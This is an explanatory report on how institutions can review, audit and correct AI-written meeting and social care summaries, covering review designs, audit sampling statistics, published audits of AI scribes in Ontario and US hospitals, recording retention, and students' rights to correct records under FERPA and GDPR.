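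Rowley, in *Scribe and Prejudice*, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers in its study "assume full responsibility" for the tools, even though they differ significantly on how much checking the tools need. The institute warns that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for a tool's mistakes. Bruff considers it unclear whether the social worker, others in the care system or the companies that make the models would be liable for a harmful decision.

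Reviewers also have no way to see some errors. Parker gives the example of slight but persistent gender bias, which a social worker would find harder to spot than a false statement. Rickman found this kind of bias only by comparing pairs of summaries. It makes little sense to hold reviewers responsible for finding such errors.

An AI scribe can stay outside Britain's medical device rules partly because a clinician will review its work, but there is limited evidence on how well clinicians do that. In July 2026 the medicines regulator confirmed that tools intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review don't count as medical devices under existing law (MHRA, 2026). Clinicians remain responsible for verifying the output. The regulator also tells users to consider what they need for safe deployment, and NHS England has its own guidance.

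Review may earn public trust whether or not it catches errors. The Social Science Research Council lists public trust among the aims of keeping a "human in the loop", along with protection against machine errors. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested attitudes to AI notes in a social care assessment. According to the CELCIS slides on the experiment, 1,127 carers read one of three scenarios, in which a social worker took notes by hand, used the AI tool Magic Notes and checked the summary, or used Magic Notes with no mention of a check. Carers in the last group rated the process far lower. Checked AI notes scored higher than handwritten ones on some measures, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy.

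The carers were told that the social worker had checked the summary, but not how well. A council could therefore get the same approval for a two-minute skim as for a careful comparison, unless people ask what the check involved.

Defenders of review can point to the false report of suicidal thoughts, which a social worker caught because she read the record. Many social workers accept the duty to check records as part of their professional ethics, and a named reviewer gives a family somebody to ask about a mistake. Parker also suggests that AI records, used responsibly, might be as good as or better than the notes of an overstretched social worker, which also contain errors. If so, an imperfect check on an AI draft could still leave families with better records than they had before.

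That is a good reason to keep human review, but not to leave the reviewer with all the responsibility. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for doing a check her employer has defined, and the employer responsible for whether the check works and whether she has time for it. The supplier should be responsible for the accuracy of the draft. England's first national guidance on AI in social care, published in November 2026, goes some way towards this. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said at its launch that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing and supporting the use of AI. But the guidance is non-statutory (Department for Education, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, 2026), so its principles don't create new legal duties for councils.

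### Better ways to check

An institution can make review easier by changing what the reviewer sees or what happens before the software starts writing. Researchers have tested very few of these designs on AI summaries.

| Design | What it can catch | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with the recording | Errors in both the transcript and the summary | Slow, and someone has to keep the recording | Partly tested, on memory of a false police report |
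| Link each claim to the transcript | Fabrications and wrong speakers | Omissions have no link, and the transcript may be wrong | Tried by four social workers, without a catch rate |
| Write notes before reading the summary | Omissions and changed decisions | The notes may be incomplete | Apparently untested for this purpose |
| Add a second reader | Errors the first reader overlooked | The second reader may have no source, or trust the first | Apparently untested |
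| Confirm decisions aloud | Misunderstandings about decisions and tasks | Covers only what the chair repeats | Apparently untested |

Comparing a summary with the recording is the form of review with the best evidence behind it, but the experiment by Spearing and colleagues measured people's memories and perceptions, not how many errors they corrected in an office document.

A reviewer can shorten the comparison by listening only to the parts of the recording that cover the decisions and tasks in the summary. An hour-long meeting might produce three decisions and five tasks. If finding and replaying each one takes a minute, she can check them all in eight minutes. This would have caught the missing "not" in the fee decision, but it wouldn't find a decision that the summary left out.

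Links speed up the comparison because the reviewer can click on a sentence and see where it came from. *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, reports a risk of links that they observed in South Korea. Four social workers who visit older people at home used an AI scribe called Care Fish for two weeks. They found and corrected errors while re-entering its records into their usual system, but this doesn't show how many they missed.

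The recordings and the AI's citations also gained some authority, and the social workers began to check their own observations against them. If an old man says he is eating well but the social worker sees an empty fridge, a link to his words proves only that he said them, and she should still be able to record what she saw.

The re-entry step may have helped staff catch errors, because typing a record into another system requires dealing with each part of it, while someone who copies and pastes can move the whole text without reading it. *For the record* reports that most of the AI scribes in one comparison required copying and pasting. Retyping everything would use up much of the time the tools save, but staff could type the decisions and tasks and paste the rest.

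Notes that a reviewer writes before opening the summary give her a record that the summary hasn't influenced. According to Community Care's *AI in social work* (2025), the British Association of Social Workers advises its members to keep taking notes during assessments, partly because AI tools may ignore tone of voice and body language. Three lines would be enough for most meetings, though taking notes reduces the freedom to concentrate that people value in these tools.

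A second reader can help, but less than it might seem. If a second person independently caught 60% of the eight errors that the first missed, about three would remain. In practice, the errors that the first reader missed are hard to see, and the second may assume that the first has already checked the summary thoroughly. If she catches only 20% of them, more than six will remain. She would probably be more useful doing a separate job, such as listening for objections that the summary omits, than rereading the same page.

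The chair can confirm decisions aloud before there is a summary to check. In the last two minutes of a meeting, the chair reads out each decision, who will do what, and by when, and people correct anything that sounds wrong while their memories are fresh. This also gives the software a clear sentence to transcribe in place of "right, let's do that then". In a meeting of twelve people, those two minutes take up 24 minutes of staff time. The software can still transcribe the chair wrongly or add a task nobody agreed to, so someone still has to compare the chair's list with the summary. But if the head of department had asked at the end of the call who was going to rewrite the module handbook, the lecturer could have answered before the software put her name beside it.

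## Auditing summaries and correcting the record

A university needs an audit to find out how often its software assigns work that nobody agreed to do. Having the chair read out the tasks at the end of a meeting may prevent one mistake, but it won't show how common such mistakes are. Auditors compare a planned sample of summaries with their sources and count the errors, including those that reviewers failed to correct before other people used the summaries. Managers can use the error rate to decide whether to keep the tool, change its settings or stop using it for some meetings.

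### Running an audit

The auditors should write down what counts as a material error before they read any summaries. For university meetings, they might count a misreported decision, a task given to the wrong person, a wrong date or amount, a missing objection, or a false statement about a student. A misspelt name that everyone would recognise wouldn't count. If the auditors decide case by case, someone who likes the tool may forgive errors that a sceptic would count.

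*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of AI-written minutes, includes checking rules that an office could borrow. Two annotators checked each fact separately against the transcript alone. If someone said "around 25 euros", recording it as "exactly 25 euros" counted as an error. A proposal that people had only floated didn't count as a decision. To find omissions, the annotators took facts from minutes written by a person and looked for them in the AI version. Where no such minutes exist, an auditor can list the decisions, tasks and objections while listening to the recording, before opening the summary.

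Next, the auditors number every summary from the period and use a spreadsheet to pick a random sample for each type of meeting. If hosts choose which summaries to send in, they will probably send good ones. The auditors also need the software's first draft, to judge how well the tool works, and the version that staff filed, to see which errors reviewers missed.

Two people should independently compare each summary with its source, then settle their disagreements and report how often they disagreed. This works best when the question is narrow. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two reviewers agreed in 39 of 40 cases on whether particular mistakes had reached a medical note. Less suitable checkers can be unreliable. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers recruited 124 people online to mark errors in short summaries. Only 24% passed two attention checks,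 despite being offered a bonus for passing, and many marked errors where there were none. An office should therefore give its auditors a few practice summaries with known errors before the real audit.

Auditors should also record how serious each error is. At UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, doctors rated errors in AI-written notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives examples for each level. A note that wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes got a 4. A note that reported the results of one heart test as those of another got a 2, and so did one that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, though the patient might have rated that error higher. A school would be sensible to ask a parent or student representative to help set its scale.

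Checking summaries takes a lot of time. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten doctors spent more than 120 hours on 200 summaries of medical research, or at least 36 minutes per summary. If two auditors each listened to full recordings of 120 one-hour meetings, they would need 240 hours between them. They could instead each spend eight minutes per meeting checking the decisions and tasks in the summary, then listen to a random ten-minute stretch for anything the summary left out. That would take 72 hours in total. Since they would hear only a sixth of each meeting, they would have to multiply the omissions they found by about six to estimate the total.

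The auditors' report should give the number of summaries they checked, the errors by type and severity, and what the institution will do about them. If most of the wrong names come from hybrid meetings, for instance, the institution might stop using the tool for those meetings until it has better microphones. It should repeat the audit after any change of model or settings, because the earlier error rate was measured on the old system. Suppliers can change a model without telling anyone, so the institution should also repeat the audit at fixed times, perhaps once a term.

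### How many summaries to check

A small audit that finds no errors is less reassuring than it seems. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If auditors find no errors in a sample of *n* summaries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is very close to 3/*n* when that limit is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 summaries without an error, the true rate could still be about 5%. To show that it is below 1%, auditors need about 300 summaries without an error.

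Usually they will find some. Suppose they check 120 summaries of departmental meetings and six contain a material error. The observed rate is 5%, but another random 120 would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for small percentages, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number checked, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 120, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 10.5%, or from one summary in 43 with a material error to more than one in ten.

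| Summaries checked | Highest likely rate if none has an error | 95% interval if 5% have an error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.3% to 10.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

Small audits are also poor at detecting improvement. If the supplier updates the model and the next audit finds three errors in 120 instead of six, the apparent halving of the error rate could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points either way.

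Auditors who sample each type of meeting separately have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose 90% of a university's summaries cover routine meetings and 10% cover individual students, and the auditors check 60 of each. They find errors in two of the routine summaries (3.3%) and four of the student ones (6.7%). The estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 6.7%, or about 3.7%. Pooling the samples would give six in 120, or 5%, which is too high because student meetings make up half of the sample but only 10% of the summaries. The separate figures are probably more useful than the overall rate, since the university may want to stop using the tool for student meetings and keep it for the rest.

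### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An audit can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, but usually from very few cases. If 12 of 120 drafts contained a material error and six still had it when staff filed them, the reviewers caught half. With only 12 errors, the 95% interval for that catch rate is 25% to 75%.

Auditors can get more cases by planting errors. They take accurate summaries, put a known error in each, and mix them with the drafts that reviewers normally check. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. If they find 12 genuine errors in the same period, the drafts probably contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20, of which reviewers missed eight. The catch rate is uncertain, with an interval of 46% to 72%, so the number of genuine errors could plausibly be from 17 to 26.

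This estimate assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally hard to spot. If the planted ones are more obvious and reviewers catch only 40% of genuine errors, the drafts contained 30 errors instead of 20. Auditors can reduce this problem by planting the kinds of error that earlier audits found and calculating a separate catch rate for each kind.

For example, suppose the 50 planted errors are 25 wrong names, of which reviewers find 22, and 25 missing objections, of which they find eight. The overall catch rate is still 60%. But if the 12 genuine errors they found were four wrong names and eight missing objections, the separate rates give an estimate of about 30 genuine errors, most of them missing objections.

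Planted errors can do harm if they get into summaries that people use. The auditors should keep a list of them, hold back each test summary until they have restored the correct text, and never put a test into a student's real file. Staff should know that tests happen, though not when, and the results should lead to better checking methods rather than punishment. Reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual, and the catch rate will then be higher than it is in their ordinary work.

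Researchers can also test a tool by planting errors in the source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated medical appointments in which an interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them in its note, and a second repeated 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated eight and the second repeated all ten. Of the ten in interpreting the clinician's words, the first repeated three and the second two. A school that uses interpreters in meetings with parents could run the same test, since errors in interpreting a parent's words may be the most likely to reach the summary.

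Auditors also miss errors, and comparing two auditors' separate lists gives an estimate of how many. If one finds 15 errors, the other finds 12, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15 × 12 / 10 = 18. They have found 17 different errors between them, so they have probably missed about one. The real number may be higher, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is often hard for the other too.

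### What published audits have found

In education, some published work comes close to an audit of this kind. Georgetown Law (2025) tested AI tools that draft special education plans, which isn't quite the same as summarising. The academic expectations in the drafts changed from one prompt to another, often when the prompts contained no new academic information. The testers also asked the tools how to bake a pie, to see whether they would stay on task. MagicSchool's did, but Playground's didn't. That result doesn't show how often either tool gets a fact about a pupil wrong.

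*Teaching at Scale* (2025) describes a university system that groups students' comments on teaching by topic, summarises each group, and combines the summaries. It cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's themes closely matched those of human coders, and it describes human review as essential for validating the results. The system also sets aside extreme or malicious comments. An auditor should sample those too, because a report that a tutor mocked someone's accent could be among them.

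The University of Cambridge is piloting AI minutes, action lists and summaries of committee papers to save time while maintaining accuracy. The project is meant to produce guidance and recommendations for the rest of the university. Comparing the minutes with recordings would make those recommendations much more useful to other universities. *AI Notetakers* (Salko, 2026), a guide for schools and universities, recommends having a person correct every summary before it goes out and following records retention rules, but it does not recommend auditing a sample.

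British public bodies have mostly measured time savings and users' opinions. The Department for Business and Trade collected its data on accuracy through diaries, which only 32% of participants completed. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, a case study of the government's Minute tool, reports that early users saved an hour on the minutes of each hour-long meeting. It describes full quality assurance of that analysis as "forthcoming". According to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*, the institute wants a national centre to support independent evaluation.

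#### Ontario's AI scribes

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for doctors and other health workers. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, had given every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals then checked the resulting notes.

The notes from all 20 suppliers contained inaccuracies. Twelve suppliers' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine suppliers' notes contained fabrications, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.

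These figures count suppliers, not notes. The 20 suppliers each produced a note from each of two recordings, so fabrications affected between nine and 18 of the 40 notes. The auditors' chart shows six suppliers with incomplete information, but this includes only those that missed details about the patient's mental health in both tests. Seventeen suppliers missed key details in at least one test.

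The scoring system did little to keep inaccurate tools out. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 available points, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Suppliers needed 371 points overall but no minimum accuracy score, so one could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Suppliers also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but nothing prevented them from running a recording several times and submitting the best result.

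The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and requiring live demonstrations. Under the guidelines, Ontario's doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software didn't make them confirm that they had. The auditors wanted suppliers to add that step, which would at least create a record, though a doctor could confirm a note without reading it.

Two recordings per supplier can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is in real clinics. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, noted that the results cover tools in use up to summer 2025 and that the software changes quickly. They saw this as a reason to test regularly, since accuracy can get worse as well as better.

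#### Audits in hospitals and clinics

UC Davis Health audited far more real notes. Of the 356 that doctors rated, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained a fabrication, and 9.3% included something said in the visit that didn't belong in the note or that the tool misattributed. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If the 356 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 3.4% to 8.2%.

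The ratings didn't come from a random sample. The hospital asked its 31 volunteers to rate notes on two chosen days, and most rated fewer than the 20 it wanted. Each doctor also judged notes of their own appointments, usually within hours and from memory. But the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so a busy institution could realistically keep using it. The hospital also found that, among the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes completely unedited. A rising share of unedited notes could mean that the tool is improving or that doctors are paying less attention, and only comparing the notes with the recordings would show which.

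*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that also had its own clinicians audit random notes. They considered the tool safe as long as someone examined each note before filing it. The paper explains that independent checks are difficult because the models are proprietary, so an institution has to judge a tool by its output. Auditors of meeting summaries also have to judge the tool this way, but they can compare the output with a recording.

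In a stricter test, researchers led by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, recorded five simulated appointments, some with accented speech, background noise or face masks. NEJM Clinician reports that 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from each recording, and that six people scored every note without knowing who or what had written it. The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower than the clinicians' on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). They were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (UW Medicine, 2026).

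Other studies have found the opposite. *For the record* reports that AI notes often score well for organisation and thoroughness on a similar scale. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes of the same appointments scored 34.6, though the AI notes were slightly less accurate. That trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, and the difference in accuracy totalled three rating points. Its clinicians wrote their notes as part of ordinary work, whereas those in the veterans' study wrote theirs from recordings and may have taken more care. A university that wants to know whether AI minutes are better than its current ones should compare them with minutes its secretaries write on a normal day.

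### Checking with a second model

Human audits are slow, so institutions may want another language model to check the summaries. The team building Local Transcribe, a British government tool for councils, plans continuous automated tests of its transcripts and summaries, including tests for bias. An officer will still review each draft, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026).

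A program that checks each claim in a summary against the source can process thousands of summaries overnight, but the result depends heavily on which model does the checking. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 flagged no fabrications, while Claude flagged them in 25.5% of the summaries. Five people then checked 200 of the models' judgements, half of them cases where the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 was too lenient and gave high marks even to summaries with minor factual errors. A university that used only GPT-5.2 might have reported that its summaries contained no fabrications.

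A checker can also raise false alarms. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a model made by Mistral assessed 103 summaries of patients' records and gave 23 of them less than full marks for faithfulness. The researchers examined all 23 and found that the problem was usually a failure to follow instructions rather than a false fact, though at least one case involved a fact, a patient's weight. Reporting 22% of the summaries as inaccurate would therefore have been misleading. Rechecking only the 23 also couldn't reveal errors the model had missed in the other 80.

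Accuracy figures for a checker need the same scrutiny as those for a summary tool. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 12.5% for a program that verifies facts in meeting summaries. People examined 150 of the program's results, but the rate comes from a single mistake, which implies that it was calculated from only eight cases. The checker made little difference to the summaries' quality, though the researchers suggest it might help more with weaker models or harder meetings.

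Older research is divided too. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) covers some studies in which automatic scores matched human judgement and others in which they barely did. *Summarizing Speech* (2025) notes that methods of evaluating summaries often correlate poorly with each other, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

Like human reviewers who use only the transcript, automatic checkers cannot detect when the transcription software has left out a "not".

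A second model is probably most useful for helping people decide which summaries to check. Auditors could examine every summary it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 summaries, and people find 30 real errors among them. If they also check 100 of the 950 it passed and find two errors, they can estimate that the 950 contain about 19. The model has then caught roughly 30 of 49 errors, and without the extra sample the auditors would not have known that it was missing more than a third.

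### Keeping recordings long enough to check them

Auditors need the source to check a summary, but institutions and suppliers often delete recordings quickly to protect privacy. SchoolAI deletes them after 48 hours. At the University of Rochester, even the summaries disappear from the Zoom portal 30 days after the meeting. An auditor who arrives at the end of term would find nothing to compare with the version in the files.

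Deleting recordings early is often right. They can contain remarks about someone's health, a child's voice or a joke that would embarrass the speaker if published. European data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. Keeping every recording for a year in case someone wants to audit a few would be hard to justify.

A university can resolve most of this conflict by choosing its sample before the deletion date. If it produces 200 summaries a week and keeps ten random recordings for the auditors, it retains only 5% of the recordings and has its sample of 120 after 12 weeks. Where the audio is kept for only 48 hours, the software would have to select recordings as soon as each meeting ends. The host shouldn't know that her meeting has been chosen until she has finished reviewing the summary, or she may check it more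 carefully than usual.

The university should store the chosen recordings where only the auditors can open them, set a date for deleting them, and mention audits in the notice that participants receive before a meeting. It can't promise that nobody else will see the recordings. The University of Colorado, for example, tells staff that AI summaries and transcripts are public records under state law and subject to disclosure.

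Disputed cases need a different rule, because the error may come to light only when someone complains. If a student has 20 working days to appeal against a decision, the institution should keep the recording of the hearing at least until that period and any appeal have ended. An institution that refuses to keep recordings could send a trained note-taker to a few randomly chosen meetings. These notes would be a less reliable standard for checking summaries than a recording, because the note-taker can miss things too.

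### Correcting the copies

In September 2024, an unapproved AI tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. To correct a mistake in those notes, the hospital would have had to write to people who no longer worked there. Colorado recommends a setting that sends the summary only to the meeting's host, who can correct it before forwarding it, so no one else receives the uncorrected version.

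Once a wrong summary has circulated, someone has to find out who received it and search for its wording in action logs, reports, minutes and personal files. If the summary wrongly said that a deadline had moved to May, a useful correction would quote that sentence, give the right one, and ask everyone to amend any document that repeats the error. A new attachment labelled "updated summary" is much less useful, because few people will compare the two versions and some may still remember the first.

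The correction should also reach people who only heard the claim. Mat-Su's superintendent, for instance, promised to correct his claim about Galena at the next board meeting. If a committee has already approved inaccurate minutes, it should agree on the correction at a later meeting and record the decision, because quietly editing a signed document would create another unreliable record.

Tracing is much harder if nobody knows which documents AI helped to write. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2026) found that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could use two general chat tools with patients' information, and that many of the clinical prompts they shared with one another were for drafting notes or summarising care. The VA had no process for labelling the results and no specific way to report errors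 involving AI, so it couldn't readily find patterns or investigate incidents.

The VA had classed its purpose-built AI scribe as high-impact, which meant testing it before use and providing human oversight. It hadn't done the same for the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspector general recommended treating the chat tools as high-impact too and including AI risks in existing safety monitoring. The department agreed, and has since begun work on reporting AI-related incidents through its normal patient safety system.

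A school or council could start by recording summary errors in a shared spreadsheet. Each entry would give the tool and its version, the type of meeting, the wrong statement and its correction, how serious the error was, who found it, and where copies had gone. The log can't give an error rate, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. But if three entries in a month involve the same meeting room, someone should probably test the microphone. After a serious error, staff can use the log to look for other summaries made with the same version and settings.

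### The right to have a record corrected

Suppose a student's file contains an AI summary of a misconduct meeting, which states that she admitted copying an essay. She says she admitted only to lending her notes to a friend.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets a university student ask her university to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading, or that violates her privacy. Parents hold this right until their child turns 18 or enters higher education, when it passes to the student. If the university refuses, it must tell her that she has a right to a hearing. The person who runs the hearing can work for the university but can't have a direct interest in the outcome.

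If the university still refuses after the hearing, she can add a statement to the file. The university must keep her statement with the disputed passage for as long as it keeps that passage, and must include it whenever it discloses the passage. Under FERPA, she can use this process to dispute the record's account of what she said, but not to reopen the decision about whether lending her notes deserved a penalty.

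In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives her the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. The university normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. She can also ask it to complete a record that leaves something out, which matters because a summary can mislead by omission. While the university checks a disputed fact, she can ask it to restrict how it uses the data. The United Kingdom's version contains the same basic rights.

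If the university corrects the record, European law also requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the student asks, the university must tell her who those recipients are. FERPA has no equivalent general duty. It requires the university to log many disclosures to outsiders, but not access by its own staff with a legitimate educational reason. An American student might therefore get her file corrected while the old summary stays in six lecturers' inboxes.

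Neither law guarantees that anyone can establish what she said. If the recording still exists, the panel can play the disputed sentence. Under the European regulation, she can ask the university to keep a recording it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim, but she has to ask before the software deletes it. Without the recording, the university would have to rely on people's memories, and some of those people may have already read the summary.
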